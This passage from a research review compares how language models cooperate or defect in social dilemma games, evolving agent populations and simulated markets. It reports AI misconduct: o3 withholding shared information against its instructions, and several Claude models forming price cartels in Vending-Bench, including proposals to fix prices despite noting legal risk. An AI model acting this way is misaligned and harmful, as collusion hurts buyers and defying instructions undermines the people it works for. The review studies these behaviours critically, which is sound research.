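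OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperated far less than their non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 almost always defected in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model tested with reasoning both off and on, and it cooperated almost as often either way. The other comparisons each pair two separate models, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap. Because the developers released the models in each pair close together, Li and Shirado assume that they share data and basic design.

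A purely selfish player gives nothing in the dictator game. The reasoning models gave less than their counterparts, but they still gave between 28 and 42 points on average. So o1 was not purely selfish, even though it defected in 84 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. It may have defected because it expected its partner to keep the points, a risk that does not arise in the dictator game. Li and Shirado did not ask the models to predict what their partners would do, so the results cannot confirm this.

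The study also tested whether models would give up points to punish another player. When one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o gave up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker in 98 of 100 trials, while o1, a reasoning model, did so in 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning model. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in one game but more in two others, so reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment.

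### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

To see what happens over time, Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game, using every possible combination of GPT-4o and o1. They did not tell the models how many rounds there would be. They ran each combination 100 times.

All-GPT-4o groups almost always cooperated, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. These figures seem to be a whole group's gains beyond the points it was given, since four players who each contributed 100 points in all ten rounds would together gain exactly 4,000.

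In mixed groups, the two models' contributions converged over the rounds. GPT-4o contributed less, especially when the group had more o1 agents, and o1 contributed more. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. A company that compared only the agents within one group would conclude that o1 was the better choice, although replacing the remaining GPT-4o agents with o1 would leave every agent earning less.

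### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. They adapted an experiment in which people could choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, each with these steps:

1. Each agent joins one of the two groups for the round.
2. It receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's project. The software multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among that group's members.
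3. Every agent has another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group can spend theirs on one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 away.

If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributes. The agents could not talk, and the software changed their identity numbers every round so that they could not single out a particular agent from one round to the next. The prompt described the rules without setting a goal.

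Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a free-rider in any round where it contributes 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
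| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, in the bottom five rows, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens. The ordinary models' contributions rose or stayed high over the fifteen rounds, while o1-mini's fell towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini settled at about 10 tokens. The other two reasoning settings swung between cooperation and defection, but they had only one run each, compared with five for the rest.

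o3-mini's contributions rose with each increase in reasoning effort, but its payoffs fell because of punishment. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment costs the group 4 tokens, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. At high effort, that would be 47.5 tokens, but the agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people had mostly punished.

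### The arguments the agents gave

Each agent wrote a reason for every decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the reasons into fifteen types. A reason could belong to several. These are some of the shares for decisions about how much to contribute:

| Type of argument | The four ordinary models | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging cooperation | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Game-theoretic self-interest | 3.6% | 35.9% |
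| Benefiting from others' contributions without giving | 0.1% | 28.3% |

Self-interest also featured in the ordinary models' reasons, 84.5 per cent of which appealed to higher payoffs. Llama-3.3-70B wrote that contributing 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong within a single round, where each token costs the giver more than it returns, although a large contribution could encourage the others to give or to send rewards. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore result from a miscalculation.

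A preference for simplicity appeared in 27.3 per cent of o1-mini's reasons for choosing a group, compared with 0.4 per cent of the ordinary models' reasons. In the group without sanctions, o1-mini reasoned that nothing would enforce cooperation and that it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested Llama and o1-mini under other conditions, with one run of each. Llama contributed at least 85 per cent of its tokens every time. When the prompt described the game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent, but it still contributed much less than Llama. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 increases the return on each contributed token for both the giver and the group, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. With one run, this drop could be chance, but an agent weighing the gains and losses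 should not contribute less when the return rises.

### Why foresight can help and hurt

In GovSim's fishery, a selfish agent that thinks ahead has reason to limit its catch if the others do, but in a single-round public goods game it has no reason to contribute. Better reasoning could therefore make the same selfish agent cooperate in the fishery and defect in the public goods game. This explanation is consistent with a small distilled reasoning model succeeding in the fishery and with o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 defecting in single-round games.

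The explanation also depends on the reasoning models playing for their own points. The prompts in the two public goods studies set no such goal, whereas GovSim's prompt tells each fisherman to optimise his long-run income. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can presumably do the same arithmetic when it thinks at length, but it contributed in 93 of 100 games.

Correct calculation also gives a less clear answer in the repeated games, where the agents did not know which round was last. Suppose that everyone contributes until somebody fails to, and that nobody contributes afterwards. In Li and Shirado's game, a player who always contributes earns 200 points a round. One who keeps her points gets 250 once and 100 a round from then on. With a probability δ of another round, contributing is worthwhile if

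200/(1 − δ) ≥ 250 + 100δ/(1 − δ), which reduces to δ ≥ 1/3.

The same calculation for Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, with all seven agents in one group and no sanctions, gives a threshold of about 56 per cent. In both games, a far-sighted selfish agent could contribute if it expected the others to contribute too, but groups of o1 agents stayed at about 20 per cent cooperation. Defecting was reasonable for each agent if it expected the others to defect, but the group still missed most of the gains that foresight could have brought.

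The commons results also vary. In Borah's game, equal groups of the reasoning model o4-mini preserved the pool less often than those of GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model. The difference in incentives between games explains the broad pattern well, but it does not predict what a given reasoning model will do.

A direct test would have one model play both a fishery game and a single-round public goods game, with its reasoning switched on and off and the same stated goal throughout. If the explanation is right, the model should show more restraint in the fishery and contribute less in the public goods game when reasoning is on.

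### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. In each of twenty rounds, an agent could ask for pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks. Sending was free and the sender kept its own copy, so an agent had no selfish reason to withhold information. An agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted, but the prompt instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

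A simple program that asks for everything it needs, answers every request and submits finished work at once completed 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues measured the models against this figure. They then automated the requests, so that a poor score would point to a failure to share, and separately automated the answers, so that it would point to a failure to ask or submit:

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
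|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 did very well when the software answered its requests but badly when o3 agents had to answer one another. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3 per cent of its private notes. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. Paying the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output.

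The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Yadav and colleagues class it with the models that fail to cooperate, because it did badly when requests were automatic. But in normal play it answered 94.6 per cent of the requests it received and did three times as well as o3. The large number of automatic requests may have disrupted its play.

Withholding earned o3 nothing directly and went against its instructions, so correct calculation cannot explain its behaviour. It seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons at length and did best, so reasoning does not always have that effect. Yadav and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking, and their output (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), but with only eight models, a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

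### Three developers' models in one tournament

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) looked for differences between developers by entering their models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Most tournaments started with 24 agents, two for each of ten fixed programs and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and then the programs and models that scored above average gained copies while the rest lost them.

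The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt told the models to maximise their total score. It also gave the chance that the match would end after each round, which Payne and Alloui-Cros varied between tournaments:

| Models | Chance of ending | Google's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
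| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in most rounds when the chance of another round was 90 or 75 per cent, and almost never when it was 25 per cent. The threshold for cooperating with a grim trigger player is 50 per cent. In the 25 per cent tournament, Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of 148 sampled written reasons from that tournament.

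Payne and Alloui-Cros's data do not support their claim that GPT-4o-mini collapsed into unconditional cooperation in a tournament where most matches lasted only one round. Its cooperation rate there mainly reflects its opening moves, which it did not adjust for the shorter matches. It still retaliated. In the few cases where a partner had exploited it and the match went on, it cooperated again about 17 per cent of the time, much as in the longer matches.

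Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined for one tournament, in which each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. All three language models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of rounds, but they differed in how often they cooperated again right after a partner exploited them: Claude did so 62.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 47.3 per cent and Gemini 9.1 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns strategic fingerprints. They ran each tournament only once and tested small models from each company, so the companies' larger models may not show the same patterns.

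### Successive versions of a model

A developer's next model can behave quite differently from its last. Felipe Affonso tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, mostly in games with an announced length of ten rounds. These are the cooperation rates for three lines of small models:

| Line | Earliest version | Next version | Latest version |
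|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI's Nano models | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | None | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, but the first figure is for a Mini model and the second is for a smaller Nano. The decline is still large when models of the same size are compared. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, did not show this decline and cooperated in 48.4 per cent of decisions.

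Claude's Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent, but part of this gap could come from their opponents rather than their size. The larger Claude models faced only fixed programs, while the Haiku models also played other language models. The opponents of GPT-5.4 and the smaller OpenAI models differed in the same way, which could also explain part of the gap between them.

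Switching on extended thinking had almost no effect on how often two small models cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 per cent of decisions without it and 26.5 per cent with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without it were within a percentage point of each other. This counts against a general rule that reasoning reduces cooperation. But the models also wrote some visible reasoning without extended thinking, so the difference in reasoning was smaller than between GPT-4o and o1.

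Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning or generation does. The larger Claude models fit this conclusion, with cooperation rates all between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, but they come from only two closely related generations. Rates ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent for OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's, so knowing only the developer does little to predict how much a model from either company will cooperate.

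The same model's cooperation rate also varies greatly between studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 8.3 per cent of Affonso's decisions and in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 14.3 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated. The studies' games and prompts differ in many ways, and the gaps between their results for the same model are as large as most of the differences between developers.

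### How the larger recent models play

Gemini and Claude, two of the more capable model families, behaved differently in the last round of Affonso's games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people.

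Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may instead fail to reason backwards from the final round. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection. A tit-for-tat player, which ignores the round number, would show similar rates against a mixture of friendly and hostile programs.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports smaller differences between three developers' reasoning models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet cooperated 56.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 per cent and Gemini 3 52.3 per cent. Cooperation varied far more with the partner, averaging 91.2 per cent across the three models with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionist ones, which cooperate just enough to keep the larger share for themselves. It was also 20 percentage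 points higher when the partner had a good reputation rather than a bad one. The overall rates near 50 per cent therefore reflect the mixture of partners more than how cooperative the models are.

### Models that remain untested

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The most capable models in Affonso's experiment were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each played only one game per setting.

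Much of the recent evidence comes from small, cheap models. Payne and Alloui-Cros used only such models, as did the October 2026 comparison of fixed and changing partners, and most of the sixteen models that Affonso tested most thoroughly were their developers' budget versions. Cost is one reason. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues paid $55.49 for a single run with o1-preview and 19 cents for one with GPT-4o-mini. But the cooperation rates of GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.4 differ by 47 points in Affonso's data, so a small model's rate can be a poor guide to that of a larger model from the same company.

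## Populations of agents over many generations

A company that runs many agents can keep the prompts that earned the most and replace the rest. Over many rounds of copying, this selection can amplify a difference between agents too small to show up in a single game, until it determines how the whole population behaves. Selection can also spread chance features of the initial strategies, such as unusual stinginess, because later agents copy the few that did well at the start.

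### A game of gifts

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies such a population using the donor game. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each. In every round, the software pairs them and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor chooses how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients then swap roles and get new partners. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor.

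An agent can therefore benefit from generosity only through its reputation. Each donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the agent it gave to had given away in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The earlier rounds matter because an agent that refuses to help a stingy agent looks stingy itself unless others can see how the agent it refused had behaved.

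In theory, the rule "help those with a good record" can withstand free-riders if qb > c, where q is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's record, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost of helping. Here b is twice c, and after the first round donors always know the recipient's latest gift, so the condition holds. But while everybody is generous, agents that give to everybody do just as well as agents that follow the rule, and if they become common, free-riders can return.

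In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before play begins. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write their own versions, and the game starts again, for ten generations in all. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed end. This is true when players know the length of the game, but Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents the number of rounds.

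They measured cooperation by the agents' average resources at the end. Because gifts double and recipients can pass them on, small differences in generosity compound even within one generation. If every donor always gave the same share, the averages would be:

| Share given | Average resources after twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | 3,483 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

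Agents that always gave 54 per cent would finish with 554 units on average, while agents that always gave 44 per cent would finish with 238. A modest difference in generosity between two models can therefore produce a large difference in their resources.

### Three models over ten generations

Average resources rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell for GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had nearly always contributed in Li and Shirado's single-round games, so a high rate of cooperation in one generation may not last.

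The written strategies changed in the same direction. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open with a gift of 40 per cent, and one in the tenth with 62 per cent. For GPT-4o, the corresponding gifts were 20 and 6 per cent. Claude's later strategy also included larger gifts near the end of the game, although agents could not know when the end was near. Selection cannot remove a useless instruction like this one, because it does not put the agent at a disadvantage.

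Claude generated cooperative communities in only three of five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes write that it does so "reliably". First-generation agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. The researchers suggest that a society below some threshold of initial generosity is bound to end in mutual defection.

Five runs are too few to establish a threshold. Even if early generosity had no influence, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten. Researchers could test the idea directly by starting several populations with strategies of a chosen generosity. Whether or not there is a threshold, the runs show that the same model and prompt can produce either a cooperative society or an uncooperative one.

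### The option to punish

In a second version, a donor could instead punish the recipient by spending some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. With this option, Claude's average resources rose substantially, Gemini's fell and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65 per cent and Claude's in 0.06 per cent.

Claude's figure amounts to about four punishments in the 7,200 encounters of its five runs, too few for the punishments themselves to explain the improvement. The threat of punishment may have made the agents more generous. The new prompt also reminded them that others might punish them, and that sentence could have raised their gifts even if no agent would ever have punished anyone. Running the experiment with the warning but without the option to punish would help separate these explanations.

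### Selection or biased rewriting

Claude's progress may be due more to how new agents rewrite the survivors' strategies than to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model shifts strategies in the same direction each time it rewrites them, the population will change even when survival is random. There is also some evidence of selection, since the more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of Claude's best run and only two of GPT-4o's.

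Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran the missing control, though in an experiment on arithmetic. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. The agents earned money for answering, and the software replaced bankrupt agents with new ones. Claude wrote the new agents' prompts by rewriting those of the most profitable survivors. The agents did not know how the market paid and received no feedback.

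In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In a market that charged for each piece of text an agent wrote but did not fine wrong answers, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, because selection for short answers had removed the working that made answers correct. In the control, the software randomly chose which agents to replace and which prompts to copy, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), but it is large enough that comparing the first and last generations could badly overstate the effect of selection.

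Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each agent's ancestry. In eight of ten runs of the market that charged for text, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, which replaced about as many agents per round. The winning founder probably didn't win by chance, since a prompt that produced short answers had an advantage. But its descendants also inherited the rest of its prompt, which in a social dilemma could include a generous or selfish opening move.

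### Competing strategies

The donor-game agents decide on each gift as they play. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) instead had models write complete strategies in advance. They told ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and collected 25 strategies for each attitude. ChatGPT-4o then turned all the strategies into programs, so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison.

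A population of twelve agents then evolved by a standard method called a Moran process:

1. Every agent plays 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against every other, using a randomly drawn strategy with its own attitude in each match.
2. The software copies one agent, with a probability proportional to its total points, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random.
3. The process repeats until all twelve agents have the same attitude.

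If the attitudes earned equally, each would win, by taking over the population, as often as its initial share. With four agents of each kind, that is 33 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with the standard prompt, the aggressive attitude won 14 per cent of the time for ChatGPT-4o and 4 per cent for Claude. The cooperative attitude won 53 per cent of the time for ChatGPT-4o and 49 per cent for Claude, and the neutral attitude won the rest.

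The split between cooperative and neutral strategies means little, because both mostly began by cooperating and then played something like tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either could not distinguish the two attitudes in this game or lean towards cooperation when told to be neutral.

The result depended more on the initial mix for ChatGPT-4o than for Claude. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive, aggression took over the population 66 per cent of the time for ChatGPT-4o, close to its initial share, and 36 per cent for Claude. This is because, based on average scores, an aggressive ChatGPT-4o agent would earn a total of 21.37 points per round against its eleven opponents, and a cooperative one 21.38. For Claude, the totals are 16.64 and 20.23, so cooperative agents had a clear advantage even as a minority.

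ChatGPT-4o's population therefore started near a tipping point. The aggressive attitude earns more when there are nine aggressive agents, and the cooperative attitude earns more when there are seven. A single chance replacement in the first step can determine which attitude selection favours from then on.

### The same contest with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the contest with four newer models and 500 trials per condition. Both studies used three kinds of prompt. The standard one described the game directly, another hid it in a story such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy. When eight of the twelve agents were aggressive at the start, aggression took over in these shares of trials:

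| Model | Standard prompt | Story | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Aggression never exceeded its initial share of 67 per cent, so selection never favoured it. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with a model's developer. But the four newer models differ by only 24 points with the standard prompt, while changing the prompt shifts a single model's result by 24 to 47 points. Developers are also harder to compare than in the original study, because each company's own model wrote the code for its strategies.

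All 500 trials reuse the same 25 strategies per attitude, so they measure how selection affects those particular strategies. Another set generated by the same model might perform differently.

The harm from an aggressive takeover also varies. Under the standard prompt, aggressive Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents earn 1.00 point per round against one another, the score for constant defection. After self-criticism they earn 2.43, not far below the 3 points for full cooperation. The rewritten strategies spread more easily partly because they were less aggressive.

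Both studies also added noise by reversing each move with a probability of 10 per cent, which makes an accident hard to distinguish from an attack. With noise and an aggressive majority at the start, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of trials with the newer models, close to the 67 per cent expected by chance. Noise reduced the advantage of cooperative strategies so much that the initial mix largely determined the winner.

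### Mixed populations and larger groups

Agents from different developers will probably meet one another, and GovSim showed that mixed groups can behave differently from uniform ones. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini into one population of 512 agents. Each agent had a model and an attitude, either selfish or collective. After each generation, every agent compared its earnings with those of one randomly chosen agent and sometimes copied that agent's model and attitude.

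Selection was weak, but the experiment ran for 2,000 generations, so small advantages could add up. If one agent earned 5 points more than another on a scale from 0 to 100, the poorer agent would copy the richer one with a probability of 51.2 per cent, and the richer would copy the poorer with a probability of 48.8 per cent. If selfish agents kept that advantage over collective agents, a population split equally between the two would have about twelve selfish agents for every collective one after 100 generations.

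The agents played in groups of 4 or 64. Besides a public goods game and a shared resource, they played a collective-risk game, in which at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. Efficiency is 0 per cent for the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent for the highest:

| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Efficiency | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Efficiency |
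|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective agents, but a group of 4 sometimes does, and its members' high earnings then encourage others to copy them. Contributing also costs less in small groups. With a multiplier of 2 in the public goods game, contributing one coin costs the giver half a coin in a group of 4 and about 97 per cent of a coin in a group of 64. Using a larger multiplier in the larger groups would keep that cost the same and isolate the effect of group size.

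Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies made up 65 per cent of the final population in the public goods game with large groups, and 80 per cent in the collective-risk game. The same model had some of the lowest rates of aggressive takeover in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player contests. Tit-for-tat can punish a defector in a pair, but agents in these larger groups saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not single out a defector.

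Other rules can make selection favour cooperation. *CoopEval* tested mixed populations under rules that support cooperation, such as binding contracts and reputations, and increased the share of models that earned more than average. After selection, 90 to 100 per cent of outcomes under these rules were cooperative. The models' ranking also changed. In a public goods game with contracts, Qwen-30B fell from second best in the initial mixture to second worst at the end. A model's success in a tournament therefore depends partly on opponents that selection may soon remove.

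### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

Two shops that both charge high prices earn more than two that compete, but each can gain by undercutting the other. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, but if they cooperate, they are colluding and buyers pay more. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this problem and ask how agents could learn to cooperate without also colluding.

Most market simulations have no generations, but *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar process, repeatedly revising the agents' prompts to increase profit. Agents with the original prompt already set prices above the competitive level. Three rounds of revision made their prices more stable, and the collusion carried over to markets the agents had not seen. A company that kept its most profitable prompts could therefore end up with colluding agents without asking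 for collusion.

Collusion does not always raise profits, however. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where buyers and sellers both make offers, sellers colluded more when they could message one another, but they often earned less when they did. Selection for profit would tend to eliminate that kind of collusion.

Collusion also depends on the number and type of sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents told to value future profits raised prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Agents told to care mostly about present profits set competitive prices. Collusion also failed when language models faced sellers that used an older learning algorithm, which could not interpret the models' attempts to coordinate.

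These agents took the future and the number of rivals into account, as self-interested sellers should. Wording also matters here, as it does in other games. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions substantially changed how far prices rose, and that the agents' concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

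More realistic tests give an agent a business to run. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, models operate vending machines and try to make as much money as possible. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the later model still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Cartels were common again with Claude Fable 5, which formed them in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

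According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 noted at one point that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed that the sellers divide up the products or set minimum prices. It also paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 was evidently willing to cooperate with rival sellers but not with its customers, which the goal of making money would explain without any general disposition to cooperate.

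## Rival explanations and attempts to test them inside the model

Claude Opus 5 may have tried to fix prices because its prompt told it to make money, but goals in the prompt cannot explain most of the other results. At least four broader explanations are possible. A model may recognise a textbook game and repeat what people usually say about it. It may intend to cooperate but misjudge the consequences of its choices. It may play whatever character the prompt suggests. Or it may follow a stable rule of its own that depends on the situation. Each predicts that different changes will matter:

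| Explanation | Should change behaviour | Should not change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook recognition | Disguising the game so that the model no longer recognises it | New details in a game it still recognises |
| Misjudged consequences | Telling the model what its choice will lead to | A new story that leaves the calculation equally easy |
| Role play | Suggesting a different kind of character | New payoffs for the same character |
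| A stable rule | Different incentives, partners or chances of meeting again | New units, labels or layout |

These explanations can be combined. A model might recognise one game, miscalculate in another and play a role in a third.

### Recognising a textbook game

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) applies the textbook explanation to a study in which groups of models seemed to develop shared social conventions. The models' training data probably included research on coordination games. The models may have recognized such a game from the payoffs in the prompt and given the known answer. Recalling that answer and developing a convention would lead to the same choices, so researchers cannot tell which happened by watching the models play.

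One result from Kundu and colleagues fits this explanation. When the prompt did not mention similarity, nearly all their models defected in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, which is the standard textbook answer. The results from Robinson and Burden's stories fit less well, because framing changed the models' decisions just as much when the models had explicitly identified the prisoner's dilemma.

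The explanation is also hard to refute. Textbooks recommend defection in a single round but praise tit-for-tat in repeated play, so a model repeating textbook advice could either cooperate or defect.

A better test separately records whether the model recognises the game and how it plays. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe, rewriting the rules in several ways that kept the same possible moves and outcomes. In one version, a small Gemini model recognised the game in only a quarter of its written reasoning but still played almost perfectly. When the rules took the form of a story, it recognised the game even less often, but its play declined far less than its recognition.

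Playing tic-tac-toe well therefore did not depend much on recognising the game. Tic-tac-toe is not a social dilemma, but researchers could disguise the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. If a model cooperated at the same rate whether or not it recognised the game, its cooperation would be unlikely to come from recognising a textbook problem.

### Good intentions and wrong calculations

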